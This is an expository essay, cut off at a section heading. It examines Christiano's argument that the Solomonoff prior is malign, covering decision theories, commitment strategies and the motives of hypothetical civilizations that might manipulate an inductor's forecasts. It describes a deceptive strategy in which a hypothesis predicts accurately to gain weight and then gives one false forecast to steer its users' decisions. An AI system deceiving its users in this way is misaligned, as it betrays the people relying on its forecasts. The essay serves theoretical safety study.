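# Why civilizations in other computable universes would bother to influence Solomonoff inductors

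## What the argument claims and where motive comes in

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of a stream of data. It gives short programs more initial weight than long ones, discards programs that get the data wrong, and predicts by taking a weighted average of what the remaining programs print next. No algorithm can compute the required probabilities exactly, but theorists value the method as a precise version of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

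In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that Solomonoff's method of prediction has a weakness. Some short programs describe entire universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent life. That life might deliberately arrange what its universe outputs to change the decision of someone in another universe who uses the method. The debate since then has taken place mostly on online forums. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 on versions of the argument. The would-be manipulators never observe the person they are trying to influence and never learn whether they succeeded, so it is fair to ask why they would try.

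### The universal prior

Take a universal machine *U*, a computer that can run any program. It reads the program as a string of bits and prints its output one bit at a time, with no erasing. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, gives a finite string *x* the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ast}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits and *x*∗ means any output that begins with *x*. The sum runs over all the programs whose output begins with *x*, and each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. Both *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) write the formula this way. There is an easy picture behind it, which *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* takes as its starting point: toss a fair coin for every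 bit of the program and run whatever comes up. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular 20-bit program is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and *M*(*x*) is the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*.

To predict, one conditions on the data seen so far, which comes down to a division:

$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Here *x* is the data, *b* is a candidate for the next bit, and *xb* is the data followed by *b*.

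*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) uses the example of the data 0101. The prediction for the next bit depends on how *M*(01010) compares with *M*(01011). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program that prints 01 over and over takes 20 bits, and the shortest one that prints 0101 and then only 1s takes 25. Both fit the data. The first is 5 bits shorter, so it gets 32 times the weight. If we ignore every other program, the probability that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. Seeing that bit rules out one of the two programs. An inductor is any agent or device that predicts in this way, or that reasons about what the calculation would give.

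When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, their relative odds depend only on the difference in their lengths. A 10-bit difference favors the shorter one by about 1000 to 1, and a 20-bit difference by about a million to 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same rule to scientific theories, whose prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to state them. Similarly, if a hypothesis depends on something that happens only one time in a thousand, its probability falls by as much as if its program were about 10 bits longer.

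A program's running time doesn't affect its weight in the Solomonoff prior. A program that runs for billions of years before printing its first bit has the same weight as a program of equal length that prints immediately. Much of the strangeness that follows comes from this.

### Universes as hypotheses

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who feed an inductor readings from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones. Those readings will record what a person in a sealed room says after a year of thinking, so a good forecast gives them the person's conclusions in advance, and they act on it. They hope the forecast comes from the intended model, which consists of the true laws of physics plus a specification of where the sensor is and how it turns events into bits.

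A hypothesis of this kind has two parts: a universe and an output channel, which is the place in the simulated universe from which the program reads the bits it prints. For example, Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that a simple rule updates at every tick. A program could simulate the grid and print the state of one cell at regular intervals. As Xu suggests, it could instead report whether a certain pattern is present in a certain region, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. Each is a different output channel for the same universe and takes some bits to describe.

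Specifying the universe itself may take surprisingly few bytes. Xu notes that hobbyists competing to write the shortest programs have implemented the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a sampling rule might together take about 16 bytes, but defends only a range of 10 to 1000 bytes. The least well-supported part of the guess is the 8 bytes allowed for the starting pattern, an 8-by-8 block of cells. Xu bases this figure on known small patterns that grow forever or copy themselves, which are far simpler than intelligent life.

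The intended model must also specify a universe, but much of its length probably goes to specifying the channel. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, who divides the shortest program for a real planet's observations into the laws of physics, the starting conditions given those laws, and a pointer to the planet. The universal prior doesn't favor inhabited places over the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so picking out one sensor on one inhabited planet takes bits. The intended model may therefore be long enough for some other program to be shorter.

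Xu lists four ways for a program to predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and pick out the typing. Or it could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate this one, and print what they report. The fourth program could take very long to run, but Solomonoff induction weights programs by length and ignores running time. If the other universe has simpler laws, that program may be the shortest of the four.

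Xu puts humans in the role of the influencing civilization by imagining a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if not. Anyone who knew about the program could send its readers a message by moving iron to and from the Moon. This channel is so complicated that it gets almost no weight in the Solomonoff prior, and anyone seriously attempting this would look for the simplest channels within reach.

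### The argument in four links

Christiano and most later writers call the inhabitants "consequentialists", meaning only that they have preferences and act on them. This report uses "civilization" instead. The target universe is the one where somebody uses the inductor's predictions to make decisions. Manipulation means deliberately arranging the output of one's own universe to change those predictions.

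The manipulation cannot consist of lies from the start, because a program that prints a wrong bit drops out, and its inhabitants lose their influence. So the civilization first simulates other universes to work out what data an inductor there would receive, and sends those data accurately through its output channel. Its hypothesis survives and holds a share of the inductor's probability. Then, at a prediction that matters, the civilization sends something false that steers the users toward a decision it prefers. When the true data arrive, the hypothesis fails and loses its share, so all the earlier accuracy has in effect let the civilization influence one decision, or a few.

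For this to be a real problem for the universal prior, four things have to hold:

1. Short programs contain civilizations. Simple laws, run for long enough, produce life, and the life spreads.
2. The civilizations can work out how someone might read their universe. They discover that their physics is simple, consider the shortest ways to extract bits from it, and take control of those places. Inhabitants of the Game of Life might look after the region around the first live cells, since it is easy to point to.
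3. They want to change an inductor's predictions.
4. Their hypotheses outweigh the intended model, or at least hold a share large enough to matter.

The fourth link rests largely on selectivity. The length of a program depends on the machine *U*, so there are many versions of the universal prior, and a civilization can ignore everyone whose version makes the civilization's universe look complicated. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases gives a civilization an advantage of 20 to 30 bits from the first guess and another 10 from the second. Christiano and Xu think the intended model gets no such advantage. Xu admits that the figures are guesses, but they show why people take the argument seriously. Every 10 bits multiplies the odds by about 1000, so an advantage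 of 30 or 40 bits would be enormous.

The rest of this report is about the third link. The other three are taken as given, except where a doubt about them would change what a sensible civilization wants to do. For example, nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that no civilization in a computable universe can simulate anyone who uses the exact universal prior, because nothing in such a universe can compute it. This objection to the mechanism also bears on whether there is anybody worth influencing.

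The mathematical argument depends on the civilizations' motives, which Xu uses to answer an objection about program length. The objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then predicts falsely must be longer than one that stays correct, so the correct program should get more weight. Xu answers that the deceptive program contains only laws of physics, a starting state and an output channel, with no instruction to deceive. The inhabitants come up with the strategy themselves because it serves their ends, so the deception adds nothing to the program's length.

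This answer works only to the extent that civilizations develop the motive on their own. If nearly every civilization would choose manipulation, the choice adds almost no bits to the hypothesis. If one in a thousand would, it adds about 10 bits, which a 30-bit advantage would outweigh. If no civilization would do it for its own reasons, the program has to specify that peculiar desire, which brings back the extra length, and the objection stands.

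### Christiano's account of the motive

Christiano argues that a civilization that finds its physics to be simple will realise that its behaviour shows up directly in the universal prior. Controlling the prior could be useful in many ways, most obviously because it would give the civilization control over any decisions made with the prior. For many civilizations, this might also take very few resources. They would need to hold only the few regions of their universe that are easiest to specify, and before committing they would have ample time to simulate other civilizations and see how much there was to gain.

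The accompanying plan, in a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, begins with "looking across the universes we care about" for places where someone uses the universal prior for important decisions. The civilization weights each place by how much it matters to them and by how much weight the local version of the prior gives to their universe and channel. The words "we care about" presuppose a civilization with preferences about places it can never visit or observe. Christiano allowed that a fraction of civilizations might predict accurately forever, but thought most would have some agenda and eventually act on it.

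Xu illustrates a possible motive with the example of people who consult an inductor about which program to write and run next. A civilization that could influence the answer might get people in the target universe to build software that shares its values, or even software that recreates the civilization itself. It would then have gained resources in a second universe just by placing some signals carefully in its own.

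The same motive appears in a version of the argument that hardly needs the universal prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a truthful artificial oracle that advises humanity on whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilization or accept its demands. The oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle at such a moment take little compute, that someone may therefore have run millions of them, and that it is probably in one. It then forecasts whatever outcome the simulators would choose to show it. Matolcsi's simulators gain their influence by running many copies, whereas Christiano's gain it by living in a simple universe. In both versions, they use a small amount of their own resources to influence a large decision elsewhere, so any doubt about whether they would want to do so applies to both.

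Christiano deliberately requires only weak evidence of motive. We can't easily predict what an arbitrary civilization would do, but we can study our own from the inside, and if we have a plausible motive for doing something, there is a non-negligible chance that we would do it. Even a small chance reduces such a civilization's weight in the prior by only a few bits. Xu likewise describes the argument as closer to a claim that a suitable universe exists than to a claim about all universes. This approach is reasonable, but a plausible motive has to be one that would survive the civilization's own scrutiny, over what may be a very long time, by minds better than ours.

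Critics disagree about where the argument is weak. Michael Cohen, who wrote a detailed rebuttal, disputed whether a civilization could gain any such influence, given that its inhabitants cannot see what their universe outputs. He did not disagree with Christiano about why a civilization would want it. Wyeth, who came to take the argument more seriously, still lists among its requirements that the civilization care very much about this sort of influence, and suspects that caring about it may be a philosophical mistake.

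Cohen's concession leaves open whether a civilization that welcomes the idea of influence elsewhere would devote resources to it. In a later story that Christiano wrote in reply to Cohen, the civilization devotes only a tiny fraction of its resources and never gets any feedback. Judging whether it would do even that starts with the kind of influence available, since nothing the civilization does can affect the target universe through ordinary causation. The next questions are whether it cares what happens there, what resources the attempt would require, how much it could expect to gain, and how much effort that gain would justify. The answer also depends on whether the same resources would serve its ends better elsewhere, whether rival civilizations are trying to influence the same decision, and whether anyone in the target universe would act on the universal prior. A final question is how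 rare the motive could be before the fourth link fails.

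## Decide what kind of influence it would be

A civilization cannot send a signal to another universe, so any influence it has must come through how the inductor makes its predictions. People who discuss the argument have pictured this in three different ways, and they sometimes switch between them without noticing.

In the *running case*, the inductor is a machine that executes every program. Xu describes it this way in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, where the prior "is running all possible Turing machines" (a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer). A civilization inside one of these programs is physically part of the target universe, because it is a computation in the inductor's hardware. When it moves some iron, its program prints a different bit, the weighted average shifts, and the users read a different forecast. Every step is ordinary cause and effect,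 though the civilization can't watch it happen.

In the *mathematical case*, the prior is just a definition, and nobody runs the programs in it. *M*(*x*) still has a definite value, as the millionth digit of pi does. Some of the programs in the sum contain the civilization, and their output depends on what the civilization decides, so its decision determines part of the sum. This affects the target universe only if someone there has access to the true value, which would require a kind of computation that is impossible in any computable universe.

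In the *reasoning case*, the users can't compute the prior either, so they reason about which short programs contain civilizations, what those civilizations would want, and which way they would push the next bit. A person who reads Christiano's post and adjusts a forecast accordingly does a crude version of this.

Although the running case is the easiest to picture, it is also the hardest to bring about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses something close to it, a predictor with a "reflective oracle". This hypothetical device answers questions about what randomised programs will print, including programs that consult the oracle itself, and it avoids paradox by answering some questions at random. An ordinary program can make guesses that eventually settle on such an oracle's answers, but the predictor would still need unlimited computing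 power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out the usual guarantee that a universal predictor becomes accurate, which applies to data from a computable source. The guarantee would not cover a universe that contained a machine for running every program, because that universe would not be computable.

Cohen's rebuttal assumed that the civilization's program is actually being run. The simulation would continue only while its output matched the users' data and would end at the first wrong bit, so Cohen concluded that deceiving the users would be suicide for the inhabitants. Christiano replied that nobody is running all these programs. The civilization is "being imagined or reasoned about", so there is no run to cut short. But Christiano admitted that this raises a question neither had addressed, which is whether the correlation between what a civilization does and what somebody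 imagines it doing is good enough to give it a reason to act. If only a small fraction of agents act on such correlations, manipulators lose probability in proportion, and if none do, the argument fails. Christiano expected many readers to find this the main point of disagreement.

Writers on the subject call this kind of reason acausal influence. It is a reason to act that rests on one's choice being correlated with, or logically tied to, a distant event that the choice does not cause. Decision theorists have long disputed whether such reasons exist.

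### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

The dispute usually starts from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if, and only if, it expected the agent to take only that box.

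Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both boxes is worth only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential agent takes just the opaque box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its act causes. The predictor has left, so the choice cannot change what is in the box. Whatever the probability that the box is full, taking both boxes gets the agent exactly $1,000 more than taking just that one. A causal agent therefore takes both, and usually gets $1,000.

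Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes evidential from causal agents by what they maximise. An evidential agent picks the act *a* that maximises *E*(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among cases in which agents do *a*. A causal agent picks the act *a* that maximises *E*(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if something from outside set the act to *a*. Both averages are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. Sjölander also notes that decades of argument have produced no consensus on problems like Newcomb's.

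Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offer a third rule. All the theories, on their account, maximise

$$V(a)=\sum_j P(a\hookrightarrow o_j)\,U(o_j)$$

where *U*(*o*ⱼ) is the value of the outcome *o*ⱼ and the hooked arrow stands for "supposing that I do *a*, the outcome is *o*ⱼ". They disagree about what one should hold fixed in making the supposition. An evidential agent treats *a* as a piece of news and updates on it. A causal agent changes the act and everything downstream of it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and changes that output wherever it turns up, including inside anybody who has an accurate model of the agent.

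Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on different sides of the universe. Both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336, though neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators that both happen to be pink do not have it, because you would learn nothing about the other's color by painting one green. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is like a second calculator, so an agent that follows functional decision theory takes one box.

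FDT and EDT recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, since smoking does not cause cancer and the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning. Under FDT, a civilization must therefore ask whether the inductor is more like a predictor that models its reasoning or more like the lesion.

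Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had already described something very close to the mathematical case. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program *S* that receives an input *X* and must choose an output *Y*. If *S* returns *Y*, every program that calls *S* or a logically equivalent subroutine on that input receives *Y*. An agent with preferences about how various programs run can therefore satisfy them by choosing its output well. Manipulation is a straightforward application of this idea, with a civilization in place of *S* and the universal prior in place of the programs that call it.

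Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). According to LessWrong's topic page *updateless decision theory*, UDT selects the policy (a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation) that is best according to the beliefs the agent had before observing anything. CDT and EDT select the act that is best according to the agent's current beliefs. The difference between UDT and FDT rarely matters below, so the table groups them together.

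### What each theory recommends

Each entry assumes that the civilization cares about the outcome in the target universe and that the price is right.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running case** | Manipulate. Its acts cause the printed bits, if it is inside the inductor. | Manipulate. Acts that cause a forecast are also evidence of it. | Manipulate. Causal dependence is one kind of subjunctive dependence. |
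| **Mathematical case** | Don't. No act causes a mathematical fact. | Manipulate, unless it already knows the value or what the users did. | Manipulate. The sum includes the output of its decision function. |
| **Reasoning case** | Don't, because the act cannot change the forecast. Commit early if the inductor may be simulating it. | Manipulate if its choice is evidence of what the inductor expects. | Manipulate if the inductor models its decision procedure, but not if the link is only statistical. |

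The "if" in the causal entry for the running case matters because a civilization can work out its physics without learning whether an inductor is running it. Neal (2026), who defends CDT, addresses this kind of uncertainty in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He argues that a predictor relying on statistical patterns could beat chance but never get close to perfection, and that a person facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, so the person choosing could be the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into the box. With even odds of being simulated, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain and a 50% chance of giving up $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking one box in this case, provided the simulated person wants the real one to be rich. Similarly, the strength of a causal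 civilization's reason to manipulate is proportional to its credence that it is inside an inductor.

The evidential entry for the mathematical case holds only if the civilization hasn't seen the users' decision. If it runs its simulation of the target universe past that point, it will see what the users did, and its own choice will no longer be evidence about anything it cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, and an evidential agent who foresaw this would pay for a blindfold. An evidential civilization would therefore need to stop its simulations just before the decision, or commit to its own choice before looking. An updateless civilization could watch to the end and still carry out its plan, because it acts on the beliefs it had before watching.

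FDT has its own difficulty, because to compare its options the civilization must work out what *M*(*x*) would be if its decision function gave an output that it doesn't give. This is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 came to 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate the probabilities, and asks why an agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. That supposition involves no false arithmetic, but in the mathematical case it seems to remove the motive for influencing *M*, because *M* already sums over agents of every kind and has the same value whichever of them one turns out to be.

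So a civilization that follows CDT has no direct reason to manipulate the inductor in two of the three cases, and the third requires a machine that a computable universe cannot contain. Christiano gets around this by having the inductor do a small amount of simulating.

### The commitment case

Suppose that an inductor of the reasoning kind checks its guesses by simulating the early history of some civilizations, or of individuals or algorithms within them. Christiano thinks that this gives even a causal reasoner a normal reason to act, and calls it in some sense the most robust version of the argument. Spelled out, it goes like this:

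1. The inductor wants the probability that the next bit is 1. It suspects that some short programs contain civilizations that will print a 1 to sway the users, but it can't run those programs all the way to that point, which may lie billions of years into their histories.
2. So it runs a few of them through their early stages, until the inhabitants discover the idea of manipulation and debate it.
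3. It looks for a binding commitment to manipulate later. If it finds one, it raises its estimate that the program will eventually print the 1, its forecast shifts, and it ends the simulation.
4. The inhabitants, at the time of their debate, can't tell whether they are living in such a check. If they are, their commitment causes the forecast to shift. If they aren't, it shifts no forecast and leaves them with a bill to pay later.
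5. They weigh the two possibilities. Let *s* be their credence that they are in a check, *V* the value to them of shifting the forecast, and *C* the cost of carrying out the plan. They commit if *sV* > (1 − *s*)*C*.

If the civilization puts *s* at one in a thousand, the prize has to be worth at least 999 times what the civilization gives up. That is demanding, but the calculation doesn't involve influence across universes. The civilization only needs to be unsure where it is, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. The simulation will end whether or not its inhabitants commit, so the fear of switching themselves off, on which Cohen's objection depends, gives them no reason not to commit.

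The commitment has to bind. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a traveller dying in the desert a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. A causal agent has nothing to gain by paying once it is safely in the city, so the driver, foreseeing this, drives on. A causal civilization will be in the same position when the time for manipulation comes. Any check will have ended long before, so it will have no reason to go through with the plan unless it has built institutions or machines that it can't undo.

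Timing makes this harder. A check that stops in a civilization's ten-thousandth year can't detect a commitment made in its twenty-thousandth. CDT gives an agent reason to bind itself only for the sake of predictions it can still affect, so a civilization that follows CDT and comes to the idea late may have no checks left to influence. Christiano similarly argues that someone can influence the inductor's beliefs only by committing early enough, by being predictable enough, or by living in a world with reflective oracles where literal simulation is possible.

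But an early civilization hasn't yet discovered that its physics is simple, let alone found the output channels. It could adopt at most a conditional resolution, such as a constitution under which its descendants will manipulate the inductor if their physics turns out to be simple enough. One advantage of committing early is that the inhabitants are closer to the inductor's own level, so it can tell whether they are sincere. A more advanced civilization might stage a commitment that only looks binding. CDT would favor the fake, because it has the same effect on the forecast but doesn't require the civilization to follow through.

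The inductor can also choose not to simulate civilizations to check for commitments. If nobody checks, civilizations that reason causally have no reason to make commitments, and an inductor that understood this might prefer to stay ignorant. So causal reasoners have a motive to commit only to the extent that they expect inductors to check despite the danger.

### Whether the forecast follows the choice

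Without a check, the reasoning case depends entirely on whether a limited reasoner's forecast tracks what the civilization does. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the predictor here is much less capable than the party it predicts. In Christiano's story, the civilization puts in a billion billion years of effort by minds far more sophisticated than ours, while the forecaster might be one person thinking for an afternoon. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists an accurate forecast among the argument's requirements, and says the users' reasoning about the other universe is likely to be difficult and probably only approximate.

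Under EDT, the inductor needn't track the civilization's choice well. Let *t* be the probability that the inductor expects manipulation given that the civilization manipulates, minus the probability that it expects manipulation given that the civilization abstains. If *V* is now the value of being expected to manipulate and *c* is the value given up by manipulating, the civilization should manipulate if *tV* > *c*. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor of accuracy *R*, the corresponding difference is 2*R* − 1, so giving up $1,000 for $1,000,000 is worthwhile for any *R* above 50.05%. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes experiments with a predictor that reads the agent's policy. The prizes there are $1 and $10, so the break-even accuracy is 55%. Since the civilization is supposed to gain a great deal for very little,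 a weak correlation might be enough.

However, *t* can also be exactly zero, as it is for a forecaster who has been persuaded by the general argument but has never thought about any particular civilization. This forecaster expects manipulation regardless of what any civilization does, so a civilization that understood this would not bother to manipulate, because it would get any benefit from the forecaster's belief anyway. Every other civilization could reason the same way, and then the belief would be false.

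A better forecaster would account for this, and would have to predict whether civilizations really act on such faint connections. That requires modelling how they make decisions, which makes *t* greater than zero. Modelling a civilization's motives more carefully therefore gives that civilization more reason to manipulate the inductor.

Even a careful forecaster will probably think about types of civilization, and one civilization's choice barely changes the average for its type. A single vote in a large election has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that agents who follow functional decision theory can form voting coalitions, because people who reason alike are in effect choosing together. Neal holds that causal decision theory gives the right answer about voting, which is to stay at home if swaying the result is the only motive. Under functional decision theory, the civilization's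 choice could count for much more than one case, but only among civilizations that decide in nearly the same way.

Some replies to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* suggest that the forecaster doesn't need to model minds. One commenter compares the situation to a contest in which each participant gets different facts about a pyramid and has to find its volume. A good geometer can work out which of the others have enough information to solve it without knowing anything about their psychology. Similarly, a forecaster might derive what competent civilizations would do from their circumstances. This works for geometry because every competent person reaches the same right answer. But decision theory has no agreed answer to Newcomb's problem, so here the forecaster has to know which side a civilization takes, which is a fact about its psychology (or its philosophy).

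The civilization must predict what the forecaster will conclude, and that conclusion is partly about the civilization. Nostalgebraist doubts that such a circular prediction can be completed. When two universes simulate each other, each nested simulation falls further behind, so nobody inside can use one to learn their own next move in advance. Replacing the inner levels with approximations may also make the prediction wrong. Nostalgebraist compares the boundary layer, the thin film of air around an aircraft wing, which takes up almost no space but is essential for predicting the forces on the wing. A commenter answers that chess programs face a similar regress, because they model an opponent who is modeling them, and still play well even if they treat moves deep in the search as random.

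Another commenter in the same discussion thinks a reflective oracle would resolve the circularity but prevent the civilization from sending a meaningful message. If a civilization looks up its own future and then does the opposite, the oracle's only consistent answer is a coin toss, so the civilization learns nothing it could use to send a message. The counter-argument is that most situations aren't like this. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two are self-consistent, the oracle narrows the choice by 99 bits. The commenter who doubts a message could get through thinks settling the question would take a proper mathematical model, and expects one to be difficult to set up.

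Manipulation looks more like the cooperative situation. A civilization that prints a 1 to sway the users wants the inductor to predict the 1, so it has no motive to do the opposite of the prediction. That removes the paradox but leaves two stable outcomes. The inductor may predict manipulation because it models civilizations that go through with it, or it may predict none, which leaves civilizations no reason to try and makes the prediction correct. The argument gives no reason to expect the first outcome over the second. On the wider question, Christiano was mainly unsure whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to influence the inductor, and thought this might depend on how much reasoning the inductor had time to do.

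### The users' own decision theory

Like the civilization, the users have a decision theory, and several commenters on Wyeth's 2025 post argued about whether the right one would protect the users. Wyeth calls the users' universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Adversaria simulates Predictoria's important decision makers and interferes just after they decide, so that people in Predictoria have to worry about what the simulators will reward or punish.

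Wyeth used to think that this could not count as an attack, because if the universal prior gives significant weight to the possibility that we are in a simulation, perhaps we should too. Wyeth changed position because we know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and Solomonoff induction leaves this out. An inductor without that assumption would assign a low probability to its data coming from sensors on a robot, and might favor a far-fetched explanation. Wyeth now considers the argument not obviously flawed, though still probably wrong in practice.

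One commenter described the manipulation as a bad bargain that the users make with a universe they overrate. Wyeth answered that users who follow CDT wouldn't make such bargains. They would only "pay rent" to the universe they believed they were in, and they would learn from experience if they were wrong. The commenter replied that causal agents don't try to influence distant agents but can still be influenced by them. If such a user concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations whose operators will reward it immensely for obeying, CDT recommends obeying.

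The commenter is right on this point, because manipulation works by changing the users' probabilities, and CDT takes those probabilities as given. Wyeth's further replies do limit the damage. A civilization gains little by running a trillion simulations instead of one, because picking out one of them takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of numbers. Users can also stop believing in a promised reward once it fails to arrive. But Wyeth grants that threats may stay credible longer, because users who obey never find out whether the punishment was real. A single irreversible act, such as handing over power, may also be enough.

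Could a different decision theory do better? Another commenter proposed a definition of malignity that would make the answer yes. Call the user *A* and the civilization *B*. Let *O* be everything that *A* has observed, *q* the real world, and *q*ᴮ a world in which *B* has simulated all those observations in order to influence *A*. Then *B* is malign with respect to *A* if

$$P(q\mid O)<P(q^{B}\mid O)$$

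that is, if *A* should think it more likely to be in *B*'s simulation than in the real world. The commenter then adds a logical counterfactual, a supposition about what *A*'s decision procedure outputs. *B* runs the simulation only because it expects some influence over *A*. If we suppose that *A* takes no account of the simulation, *B* has nothing to gain and will not run it. The right-hand side falls to zero, and *B* is not malign. A user who would reliably ignore manipulators therefore has few manipulators to ignore.

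This is the functional reasoning from Newcomb's problem, except that the user is now the chooser and the civilization is the predictor. A civilization that can forecast users well has less reason to try to influence those who are certain to disregard it, but its effort falls to zero only if *B* predicts *A* without error and has no other purpose in running the simulation.

A sceptic in the thread raised a more basic objection. To the user, malign hypotheses look like any other beliefs about the world. For example, its model might start to predict that most of the available actions will end terribly. To disregard *B*, the user must first work out which of its beliefs are due to *B*, and it can only use those same beliefs to do so. The commenter who proposed the definition conceded that nobody has formalised logical counterfactuals, and did not offer a test.

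## Check whether the civilization cares about other universes

A civilization could accept every argument for acausal influence and still do nothing, because it may not care what happens in a universe it can never visit. A reader raised this in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, saying that they had preferences but didn't really care about other universes, and wondering why agents inside the prior would be any different. The reader did think of one selfish reason. If people in the target universe are running the civilization's universe, influencing them might be an indirect way for the civilization to influence its own.

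Xu replied by asking whether the reader wouldn't want to fill another universe with happy people, given the chance. The reader conceded that there might be no good reason to care less about people in other universes, but thought that even an altruist would probably give other universes low priority, because swaying a universal prior is a very indirect way to help people they know very little about. Someone who buys malaria nets for a distant country, by contrast, knows roughly what the nets will do.

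Xu agreed that they were low priorities, but said they were "still on my priority list". Xu saw no basic difference between direct and indirect influence except in what each could be expected to achieve. A civilization that controls most of its universe should get to most of the things on its list, and Xu expects this to be one of them.

Xu's reply deals fairly well with the worry about ignorance. A civilization that has simulated the target universe in detail may know more about it than a donor knows about the village that receives the nets. But Xu assumes that the civilization can finish the items at the top of its list, and whether it can depends on what it wants. If it wants safety for its members and an end to disease, it can achieve both and move on to other universes. If it wants as many flourishing lives as possible, it never finishes, because any spare star could support more of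 them. Other universes then compete with home for every unit of resources.

### What different civilizations would want

The civilization in Xu's question cares impartially about welfare. A happy life counts the same in any universe, more such lives are better, and an important decision in another universe might affect billions of them. But impartial concern extends to the inductor's users, whom the civilization would be deceiving and whose future it might be taking away. It has a reason to interfere only if it would make the decision better than they would. It would leave alone users who were already going to build a flourishing world, and it might follow a rule against deception even where breaking the rule would help.

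Another commenter questioned whether such influence would be a defect in the prior, arguing that anyone who wants to have the right values should welcome a way to learn what agents in many universes value. Xu allowed that this might count in the prior's favor for a moral realist, someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone believes. So users may have the least reason to fear the civilizations with the clearest motive to influence the prior.

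A less high-minded civilization might want more copies of itself or its kind. One commenter on Xu's post imagined Earthlings pressuring a distant Dr. Evil to build replicas of them in his universe. This would increase the "measure" of their consciousness, which is roughly the total weight of the worlds in which they live. The commenter thought this was the same kind of thing as trying to improve one's chances of survival. Many people would disagree, since a duplicate's long life elsewhere doesn't obviously do the original any good. The motive makes sense for beings who regard a replica as themselves, or who value their kind whichever individuals belong to it. Manipulation suits their goal well, as in Xu's example of users who ask the inductor which program to run next.

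Xu describes the general motive as a wish to gain access to more resources in other universes. The civilization can't bring anything home, so resources there are worth having only if it values something that could happen there. Suppose it wants as much as possible of some good, such as music, mathematical knowledge, or a particular kind of crystal, and the good counts wherever it exists. Its own universe may have room for only a limited amount, so it would value a second universe as much as the first. This is probably the most dependable kind of manipulator. An equally unlimited desire that can only be satisfied at home, such as for an ever taller monument on the home planet, gives no motive to influence other universes.

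Other wants are soon satisfied. If a civilization wants a million years of peace for its members and gets them, it has nothing to gain from another universe. Wants that weaken gradually are an intermediate case, and affect how much effort manipulation is worth. But Xu's point about the list works best for a civilization that is easy to satisfy at home and also has a weak wish about what happens elsewhere, because it would have spare resources and no more pressing use for them.

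A civilization may care only about its own region or its own people. Nothing that happens in the target universe would then matter to it for its own sake, no matter how large the stakes or how easy the manipulation. It would manipulate the inductor only if someone in that universe could affect its home.

### Survival and prediction

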